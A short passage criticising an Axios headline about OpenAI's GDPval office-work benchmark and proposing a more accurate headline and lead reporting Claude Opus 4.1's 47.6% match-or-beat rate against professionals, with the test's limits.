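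Axios' headline on GDPval in September 2025 was "Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work". The best model had lost more often than it won. A headline that fits the result would be "Best AI model matches or beats experts in 48% of comparisons, OpenAI test finds", and the article could then begin:

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that experienced professionals judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than a fellow professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did best of the seven AI models tested on 220 office tasks from 44 occupations. It worked through its normal user interface and was given all the instructions and files. OpenAI did not test whether it could work out what a client needed or revise a draft after feedback.
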